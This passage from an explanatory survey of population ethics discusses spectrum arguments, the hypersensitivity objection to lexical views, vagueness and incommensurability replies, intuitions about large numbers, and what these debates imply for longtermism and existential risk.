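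Their answer is that incommensurability comes in degrees. One thing is better than another if every permissible way of ranking the options puts it higher, and *almost* better if nearly every permissible ranking does. People easily mistake "almost better" for "better". In the simplest example, four populations become larger and worse off from 1 to 4, and there are three permissible rankings:

| Ranking | Best to worst | The step it rejects |
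|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 1, 4 | From 3 to 4 |
| B | 2, 1, 4, 3 | From 2 to 3 |
| C | 1, 4, 3, 2 | From 1 to 2 |

Each step is an improvement on two of the three rankings, yet population 1 is above population 4 on all three. The majority is larger in a longer series. With a hundred populations, the same method gives ninety-nine rankings, and each step is an improvement on ninety-eight of them.

This explains why the steps look like improvements, but Hájek and Rabinowicz concede that every ranking in the model contains a threshold where no increase in numbers can make up for the loss. They illustrate this with people who spend their lives listening to Bach, Strauss, Kenny G or the local army band. All the rankings include a crucial drop from music to muzak, but in different places. A complete and transitive ranking must contain such a threshold if it puts the last population below the first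 and favours every step where enough extra people could make up for the loss. Incomplete rankings could avoid thresholds, but Hájek and Rabinowicz think their gaps would need explaining, perhaps by indecision between complete rankings, which would themselves have thresholds.

Every complete ranking that the model permits is therefore hypersensitive, though the number of rankings that favour the larger population changes gradually. If Pummer is right that it is absurd to let one slight loss outweigh any number of good lives, it is unclear why a ranking that does so should be permissible. In *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018) identify another problem. When the two ends of the series are radically unequal, blocking the argument requires an especially acute form of incommensurability or indeterminacy, which they call "radical".

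### Is it only the paradox of the heap?

A sorites argument starts from the claim that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, and concludes that a single grain is a heap. Many philosophers suspect that spectrum arguments fail for the same reason, whatever it is. Parfit answered that each step in a sorites supposedly makes no difference, while each step in a spectrum argument makes things better. Pummer doesn't think this settles the matter, because anyone who accepts the spectrum argument should also accept the version that uses Tolerance, which has the form of a sorites premise.

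Pummer objects that whether stopping partway leads to hypersensitivity depends on what the series is about. It does for the population series, but not for a series of sand piles that runs from a perfect cone to a thin, flat layer. Each pile is slightly flatter than the last but has far more grains. Suppose we deny that more sand can always make up for a slightly flatter shape. A radical jump in heapiness would follow only if adding radically more sand without changing the shape always made a pile radically heapier. That is very implausible for a nearly flat layer, which extra sand might not make any heapier at all.

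Pummer also thinks that borderline cases of "heap" are not very puzzling. Once we know how many grains there are and how they are arranged, "heap" and "not a heap" are two descriptions of the same situation. Borderline cases of consciousness seem different. As an anaesthetic gradually takes effect, it seems that at each moment there either is or isn't something it is like to be the patient. Pummer thinks "better than" is like consciousness in this respect. A critic who thinks "better" has ordinary borderline cases won't accept this, so the point about hypersensitivity is the stronger of the two.

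### Thomas's vagueness view

Thomas defends the comparison with sorites arguments by constructing a spectrum argument that vagueness clearly defuses. One pleasure *outdoes* another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. "Outdoes" is transitive. The argument uses a series of pleasures running from ecstatic to barely noticeable, each slightly less intense than the last but much longer. It seems that for any pleasure in the series, a long enough pleasure at the next intensity would outdo it.

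This holds when both intensities are ecstatic or neither is, because the longer pleasure then has the greater total. It fails only if the higher intensity is ecstatic and the next one down is not. The step premise is therefore equivalent to claiming that a slight drop in intensity never turns an ecstatic pleasure into a non-ecstatic one, which is an ordinary sorites premise. If the vagueness of "ecstatic" resolves the sorites, it must resolve the spectrum argument too.

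Thomas shows how this could work using supervaluationism, a theory on which a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the language precise. Every way of making "ecstatic" precise puts a cutoff somewhere, so it is true that there is a cutoff. But they put it in different places, so it is not true of any particular place that the cutoff is there. Each step premise fails on at most a few of these ways, so it is true or nearly true, which helps explain why every step looks right. Thomas argues that the cutoff is no special problem for applying supervaluationism to spectrum arguments, because the theory already implies cutoffs for words like "ecstatic".

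Temkin objected that each step in a sorites series moves towards the verdict on the last item, as losing a hair moves someone towards baldness, while each item in a spectrum series is supposed to be better than the one before. Thomas replies that the gradual change that matters is a different one. As the series goes on, fewer and fewer ways of making "better" precise rank each later pleasure above the first one. This can happen even if no pleasure is definitely worse than the one before it.

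Thomas does not claim that "better than" means the same as "outdoes", or that vagueness explains every spectrum argument. But the view could supplement parity, which does not by itself explain why merely comparable pleasures look like improvements. Thomas also points out that every spectrum argument produces a related sorites argument, and takes this as evidence that vagueness is involved.

Pummer replies that an indeterminate location makes hypersensitivity less arbitrary but no more plausible. If a hundred possible worlds were exactly alike in all their natural properties, it would be implausible that ninety-nine were very good and one was not good at all, even if it were indeterminate which one was the exception. Similarly, if there is definitely some level at which a slight loss outweighs any number of good lives, it hardly helps that it is indeterminate which level that is.

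Whether Thomas's example answers this depends on whether "outdoes" also involves a radical difference. Suppose the cutoff for "ecstatic" falls between intensities 80 and 79. Then a thousand hours at 80 are all ecstatic, and a thousand hours at 79 include no ecstasy. This apparently radical difference resembles the one between 99 grains and 100. Being ecstatic plausibly just consists in being intense enough, so only the label changes sharply between two nearly identical experiences.

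The jump becomes troubling if we add that one thing is better than another exactly when it outdoes it. A thousand hours at 80 would then be better than one hour at 80, presumably by a great deal, while a thousand hours at 79 would not be better than that one hour. Vagueness can explain why each step seems to be an improvement and why no particular step seems to contain the jump. But it only makes the *truth* of the verdicts change gradually. However we make "better" precise, the difference in *value* is as large as before. Thomas's example shows that spectrum arguments can fail because of vagueness, but not that this kind of jump in value is acceptable.

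A more radical reply would reject Pummer's assumption that there is always a yes-or-no answer to whether enough people at the next level would be better. *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory* (Knutsson 2021) examines logics in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. It could then become gradually less true that enough people would be better, with no level at which the answer switches from yes to no. Whether a spectrum argument is valid in these logics depends on how we state Transitivity. One version requires "A is at least as bad as C" to be at least as true as the less true of "A is at least as bad as B" and "B is at least as bad as C". Weaker versions allow a small loss of truth at each link, and these losses can add up to most of the truth over a long chain.

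Knutsson finds that several strong versions make the arguments valid, but weaker ones do not. Knutsson tentatively suggests that almost all the versions that make them valid are intuitively problematic, though a few moderately strong ones may be acceptable. Knutsson leaves open what it would mean for the claim that one pain is worse than another to be one-third true. Without an answer, it is hard to judge whether a gradual loss of truth is any easier to believe than a sudden loss of value.

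## Lexical views, many small benefits and the far future

### One excellent life or many

On Parfit's lexical view, *enough* excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones. On a stronger lexical view, a *single* excellent life is better than any number of drab ones. Thornley calls these relations weak and strong superiority in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*.

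Either kind must break the population series somewhere, but strong superiority between the two ends does not always require it between neighbours. Suppose n lives at level i have a value of i × n/(n + 1). One life at level 100 is then worth 50, while any number of lives at level 1 is worth less than 1. Yet two lives at level 99 are worth 66, which is more than one life at level 100. Level 100 is only weakly superior to level 99, because 99 lives at level 100 are worth 99, which no number of lives at level 99 can reach.

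In this model, however, the value of an extra life depends on how many other people there are, including people who died long ago. Most recent lexical views avoid this by accepting Separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which outcome is better. Thornley shows that for these views every weak break is also a strong one. Suppose one life at level 50 is worse than a million lives at 49. By Separability, two lives at 50 are worse than one life at 50 together with a million at 49, and that combination is worse than two million at 49. By the same reasoning, any number of lives at 50 is worse than a million times as many at 49. So if some number of lives at 50 can't be surpassed by any number at 49, neither can a single life at 50.

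This makes Pummer's objection more pressing. A defender of such a view who stops the series at level 50 must say that an outcome with 10²⁰ people at level 49 is not better than an outcome with one person at level 50.

### How lexical theorists reply

Some lexical theorists answer that a slight natural difference can be a large difference in well-being, as on Nebel's threshold view. Others say that the 10²⁰ people and the one person are incommensurable, so that neither outcome is better. Thornley doubts that familiar cases of incommensurability work this way. If two jobs pay the same, but one requires 40 hours a week and the other 39 hours and 59 minutes, the longer job is worse. Raising its salary might make the two jobs hard to compare, but raising it further would make the longer job better. With the two populations, adding people at level 49 makes the comparison hard, and no number of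 additional people settles it.

Thornley also argues that people who accept the Repugnant Conclusion face a similar problem. Suppose a long, turbulent life has joys that just outweigh its miseries, and we add pain one second at a time until the life is bad overall. If any two populations are comparable, some extra second of pain turns a good life into a neutral or bad one. A single life without that second is then better than any number of lives with it. To avoid this, one could say that lives in some middle range are not good, bad or exactly neutral. But given some further assumptions, for any heaven and any hell, some number of these lives would be neither worse than the heaven nor better than the hell.

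Thornley's comparison counts against anyone who objects to strong superiority between similar lives as such, but it is weaker against Pummer. If a population's value is the sum of its well-being, the crucial second takes one life from just above zero to just below it, which hardly changes the total. No number of lives below zero can make up for the loss, but only because those lives add nothing good. On a lexical view, by contrast, one person's drop from 50 to 49 outweighs any number of additional very good lives.

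### Lexical priority for extreme suffering

Many people find lexical priority more attractive for suffering than for happiness. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) shows that intuitively plausible principles imply that there is some depth of suffering that no amount of happiness can make up for, though he does not endorse this conclusion. Lexical priority also helps negative utilitarians, who seek only to minimise suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* explains that if they hold that torture is worse than any number of pinpricks, they need not prefer an outcome with torture to one with enough pinpricks.

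Baker (2024), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, tests the idea with a series of lives that contain nothing but pain, from a long life of agony to one second of barely noticeable pain. Each life is either half a second shorter than the one before or slightly less painful. If extreme suffering has lexical priority and Separability holds, then at some step ten billion of the slightly better lives are not worse than one slightly worse life. Baker finds this plausible when comparing a hellish life with barely bad ones, but not when comparing it with terrible lives just short of hellish.

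A lexical theorist might respond by giving priority to excellent lives but not to terrible ones. Baker argues that this leads to an even worse result:

1. Some number of heavenly lives, say a million, is better than any number of barely good lives.
2. Enough barely good lives can outweigh any number of barely bad lives.
3. So a million heavenly lives can outweigh any number of barely bad lives.
4. For any number of hellish lives, some number of barely bad lives is worse.
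5. So a million heavenly lives can outweigh any number of hellish lives.

Baker calls this the Repugnant Elitist Conclusion. One could avoid it by denying the second claim, but then a single barely bad life would prevent any number of barely good lives from forming a good population. The other way to avoid it is to reject the fourth claim and give extreme suffering lexical priority too, but that view faces the negative version of Pummer's objection, which is the hardest to answer.

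### "Lopsided Lives"

The same problem arises within a single life. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves to how well a life goes, while pluralists add things such as knowledge, friendship and freedom. A standard objection to hedonism is that a life in a perfect simulation would feel just like a real one but seems worse, because its friendships and achievements are not real. In *Lopsided Lives*, Pummer (2017) raises a problem for pluralism. It seems that a life with terrible pain, no pleasure and a great deal of knowledge and friendship could be good only up to a point, however much knowledge and friendship we added.

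Suppose a pluralist puts the threshold at some amount of pain, P. In a life without pleasure that contains at least P, no quantity of other goods can raise well-being above a fixed limit, whereas in a life with less pain, enough of them can raise it to any level. Pummer compares two pleasureless lives, C and D, which are alike except that C contains slightly less pain than P and D contains exactly P. If we add the same large amount of knowledge and friendship to both, C can become better than D by as much as we like, even though they differ only slightly in pain.

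Pummer considers whether pluralists could avoid this by limiting the other goods. Limiting how much knowledge or friendship a life can hold would not work, because a longer life could always hold more. Pluralists could instead say that each additional unit of these goods adds less to well-being, and that their total contribution has a limit. In Pummer's illustration, which compares painless lives with equal pleasure, going from 5 to 200 units of other goods adds 699 points of well-being, while going from 500 to 20 million units adds less than a hundredth of a point. Pummer finds it implausible that such a huge difference should matter so little when a much smaller one matters so much.

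A pluralist might do better to say that pain gradually reduces the value of other goods. Suppose each unit of other goods adds one point in a painless life, half a point when there are 50 units of pain, and nothing when there are 100 or more. In a life with a million units of other goods, each unit of pain up to the hundredth removes 10,000 points, so there is no sudden drop at the threshold. C can still become better than D by any amount, because the loss from a little extra pain grows with the quantity of other goods. But the pluralist can explain the large difference as the sum of many slight losses, one for each good. This is most convincing if the pain is present throughout the life, since it is unclear why an hour of agony in youth should make a friendship eighty years later less valuable.

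Pluralists can also deny that terrible pain limits how good a life can be. Pummer thinks this limit is harder to deny if the person is in terrible pain at every moment. He suggests that our intuitions about such lives, together with the objection to hypersensitivity, push us back towards simple theories of well-being, and perhaps towards hedonism. But hedonism avoids hypersensitivity only if it has no lexical element. In a footnote, Pummer points out that the problem returns for hedonists who think some duration of intense pleasure is better than any duration of mild pleasure.

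### Can we trust intuitions about huge numbers?

If lexical views have problems this serious, accepting conclusions such as Hangnails for Torture becomes more attractive. The main obstacle is that they seem clearly false. Some philosophers reply that nobody can picture the numbers involved, so intuitions about them are worthless. John Broome wrote of tens of billions of people that "these numbers are beyond intuition". Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, similarly argues that several distorting factors may explain the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion.

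In *Intuitions about large number cases*, Pummer (2013) argues against this scepticism. The paper uses a version of Hangnails for Torture in which each hangnail pain lasts a minute and affects a different person. Pummer grants that we cannot imagine billions of years of such pains, but he uses cases we can imagine to try to work out what we would think if we could.

Most people think two years of torture is worse than 4 years of hangnail pain, and also worse than 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 years of it. Pummer claims that many people's confidence does not fall along this series. He argues that if they would change their minds at some number of years, they should become less confident as the series approaches that number. Their steady confidence therefore suggests that they would never change their minds, which gives them a reason to reject Hangnails for Torture.

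The weak point is the premise that confidence would fall. Suppose the tipping point is ten billion years. Then 128 years is about a hundred-millionth of the way there. Even if we count doublings, going from 4 to 128 years takes only 5 of the roughly 31 needed to reach ten billion. Ten billion one-milligram grains of sand weigh as much as a ten-tonne lorry, but nobody becomes less sure that the lorry is heavier as the number of grains goes from 4 to 128. If confidence does fall over such a short stretch, it probably falls too little to notice, so we cannot tell by introspection that it has stayed the same.

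Pummer suggests we can go further by picturing a full stadium in which each person has a year of hangnail pain. With 50,000 people, that covers almost 14 of the 31 doublings. This improves the evidence somewhat, but the lorry would still seem obviously heavier than 50,000 grains.

Pummer also considers an argument for the opposite conclusion. Ten thousand minute-long hangnail pains, about a week's worth, may seem worse than one second of torture. If 20,000 seem worse than two seconds, 30,000 worse than three, and so on, the same kind of extrapolation supports Hangnails for Torture. At this rate, about 1.2 million years of hangnail pain would be worse than two years of torture. Pummer replies that many people lose confidence in these comparisons once the torture lasts for minutes or hours.

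This reply is more persuasive than the original argument. A minute of torture corresponds to just over a year of hangnail pain, and an hour to about 68 years. People can imagine these quantities, so the sceptic cannot blame the loss of confidence on unimaginable numbers. We do not lose confidence in the same way about the weight of sand and lorries. If a certain number of grains outweighs one pebble, we remain sure that a hundred times as many outweigh a hundred such pebbles. People who lose confidence about pain do not seem to be adding it up the way they add up weight. A sceptic could still say that people imagine the torture getting longer more vividly than the hangnail pains multiplying.

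Mogensen's *Against Large Number Scepticism* (2022) examines the psychological evidence for this kind of suspicion. In surveys, the amount people would pay for a benefit often hardly rises with its size. People also become less sensitive to each additional death as the death toll grows, and single victims move them more than groups do. Mogensen argues that neither these findings nor what psychologists know about the limits of the brain's basic number systems makes a convincing case for scepticism. In a discussion on the Practical Ethics blog, Pummer makes the more limited point that even if people are insensitive to scale, this may not fully explain why the Repugnant Conclusion seems implausible.

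Pummer's 2013 argument is compatible with his later sympathy for Hangnails for Torture. He argued only that people who find the claim false have *some* reason to reject it, and left open how strong that reason is compared with the reasons to accept it.

### One life or many people

The 2013 version spreads the hangnail pains across many people, whereas the version in Pummer's paper on transitivity puts them all in one life. This matters because many philosophers object to aggregation only across people. A person who has all the pains bears the whole burden, but if the pains are spread across a trillion people, nobody suffers more than one minute of mild pain.

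In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Mogensen illustrates the objection with a choice between saving someone from a premature death and giving any number of people one lick of a lollipop. Utilitarianism implies that enough licks outweigh the death. Mogensen thinks philosophers who reject consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it suitably promotes the good, are especially likely to disagree. Someone could therefore accept Hangnails for Torture within a life and still refuse to let one person be tortured to spare others a hangnail.

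Philosophers who object to aggregation are often talking about what we ought to do, and they could accept that the licks are better overall but deny that we ought to provide them. But a spectrum argument can also be about what we ought to do. Suppose we ought to save a million people from paralysis rather than one person from death. It is then hard to deny that we ought to save some number of people from a very slightly less serious injury rather than save the one. Repeating this reasoning for milder and milder injuries leads to the claim that we ought to spare enough people a mild headache rather than save one person's life.

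As with Tolerance, every step makes a comparison with the same thing, here the dying person, so the argument does not depend on whether "ought to be saved rather than" is transitive. An opponent of aggregation has to reject some step, and then a slight difference in the severity of an injury decides whether any number of people with that injury ought to be saved rather than the dying person. This may be easier to accept about duties than about value. Perhaps each person's claim to help must be serious enough, compared with the dying person's, to count at all, but that threshold would still need a defence.

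### What this means for the far future

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Pummer's papers on spectrum arguments bear on what someone who accepts this view should aim for, because the future could contain enormous numbers of people. The papers do not argue for or against longtermism itself. As Pummer says in the blog discussion, the Repugnant Conclusion is relevant to real choices even if we never face it directly, because we can use it to test the theories we use to weigh quality of life against the number of people.

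Suppose one policy would lead to a future with a trillion people at well-being level 90, and another to a future with a thousand trillion people at level 5. The second future has more than fifty times as much total well-being. If enough modest lives can always outweigh fewer excellent ones, the second policy may well be better. On a lexical view that ranks lives at level 90 above any number of lives at level 5, the first policy is better, and longtermists should care more about how well future people live than about how many there are.

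Lexical priority for extreme suffering could have more drastic implications. Baker describes a "Somber View" on which enough hellish lives make a population bad, however many heavenly lives it contains. Baker argues that, because the future will probably contain many hellish lives, combining this view with expected-value reasoning favours immediate, painless extinction. Baker finds that hard to accept, and Mogensen calls the apparent support for human extinction the greatest drawback of a similar view.

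Pummer's objection to hypersensitivity weakens the case for the Somber View, but it does not show that happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. It supports the claim that enough mild suffering is worse than any given amount of extreme suffering. To conclude that happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, we would also need to know that enough happiness can outweigh the mild suffering.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous gains

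Decisions about the far future often involve small chances of affecting vast numbers of people, and these lead to another spectrum argument. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas made a paradox of this form well known. The argument starts with a certainty of saving 100 lives. Each step multiplies the probability of success by 0.99 and greatly increases the good at stake. Each trade seems worth making if the increase is large enough. After 2,062 steps, the chance of success is about one in a billion. Transitivity then implies that a one-in-a-billion chance of something sufficiently good is better than saving 100 people for certain.

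Probability corresponds to intensity in the pain series, and the size of the gain corresponds to duration. The options are also similar. We can accept that tiny chances of enormous gains outweigh certain benefits, reject Transitivity, or say that at some step no increase in the gain can make up for a 1 per cent reduction in its probability. This last option resembles hypersensitivity. It would follow from a limit on how good outcomes can be, but such a limit faces the kind of problem that Pummer raised for limits on how bad pain can be.

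Pummer (2020) discusses this problem, without resolving it, in *Review of The Precipice*, on Toby Ord's book about risks to humanity's future. Pummer says that even if preserving humanity's long-term potential is billions of times better than saving 100 people, we may be reluctant to choose a one-in-a-billion chance of preserving it over saving the 100 people for certain. But avoiding the conclusion that we should take such chances means rejecting at least one principle about risk that seems innocuous.

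### Pummer on extinction and future suffering

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia. Ord thinks most questions about what the best future would be can wait until humanity is safe. Pummer praises the book but argues that some of these questions are urgent, because the answers affect which risks matter most.

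One example is the procreation asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create miserable people but not good to create happy ones. On this view, a peaceful extinction might be better than a future with many miserable lives, and a permanent dystopia would be terrible. Pummer therefore thinks ethical views agree more widely about preventing dystopia than about preventing extinction. He adds that dystopia seems to make up a larger share of the risk from artificial intelligence than of other existential risks.

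Ord replies that uncertainty about ethics should lead us to keep our options open, since humanity could still choose extinction later but could not undo it. Pummer answers that survival could also trap us in a terrible future. He gives some probability to the view that no number of wonderful lives can make up for certain kinds of suffering. If that view is true, a future could be extremely bad even if trillions of people flourished in every century and only one was miserable. Pummer says the full calculation may still favour avoiding extinction, but perhaps only narrowly.

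Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, takes a different approach, based on the reasons for or against an act from the point of view of particular individuals. He distinguishes requiring reasons, which can make an act morally required, from permitting reasons, which can only make it permissible. The suffering in a possible life gives us a requiring reason not to create it. The happiness in it gives us only a permitting reason to create it, which can justify doing so despite the suffering. This suggests that the happiness of future people could make it permissible to continue the species, but would not by itself make it a duty.
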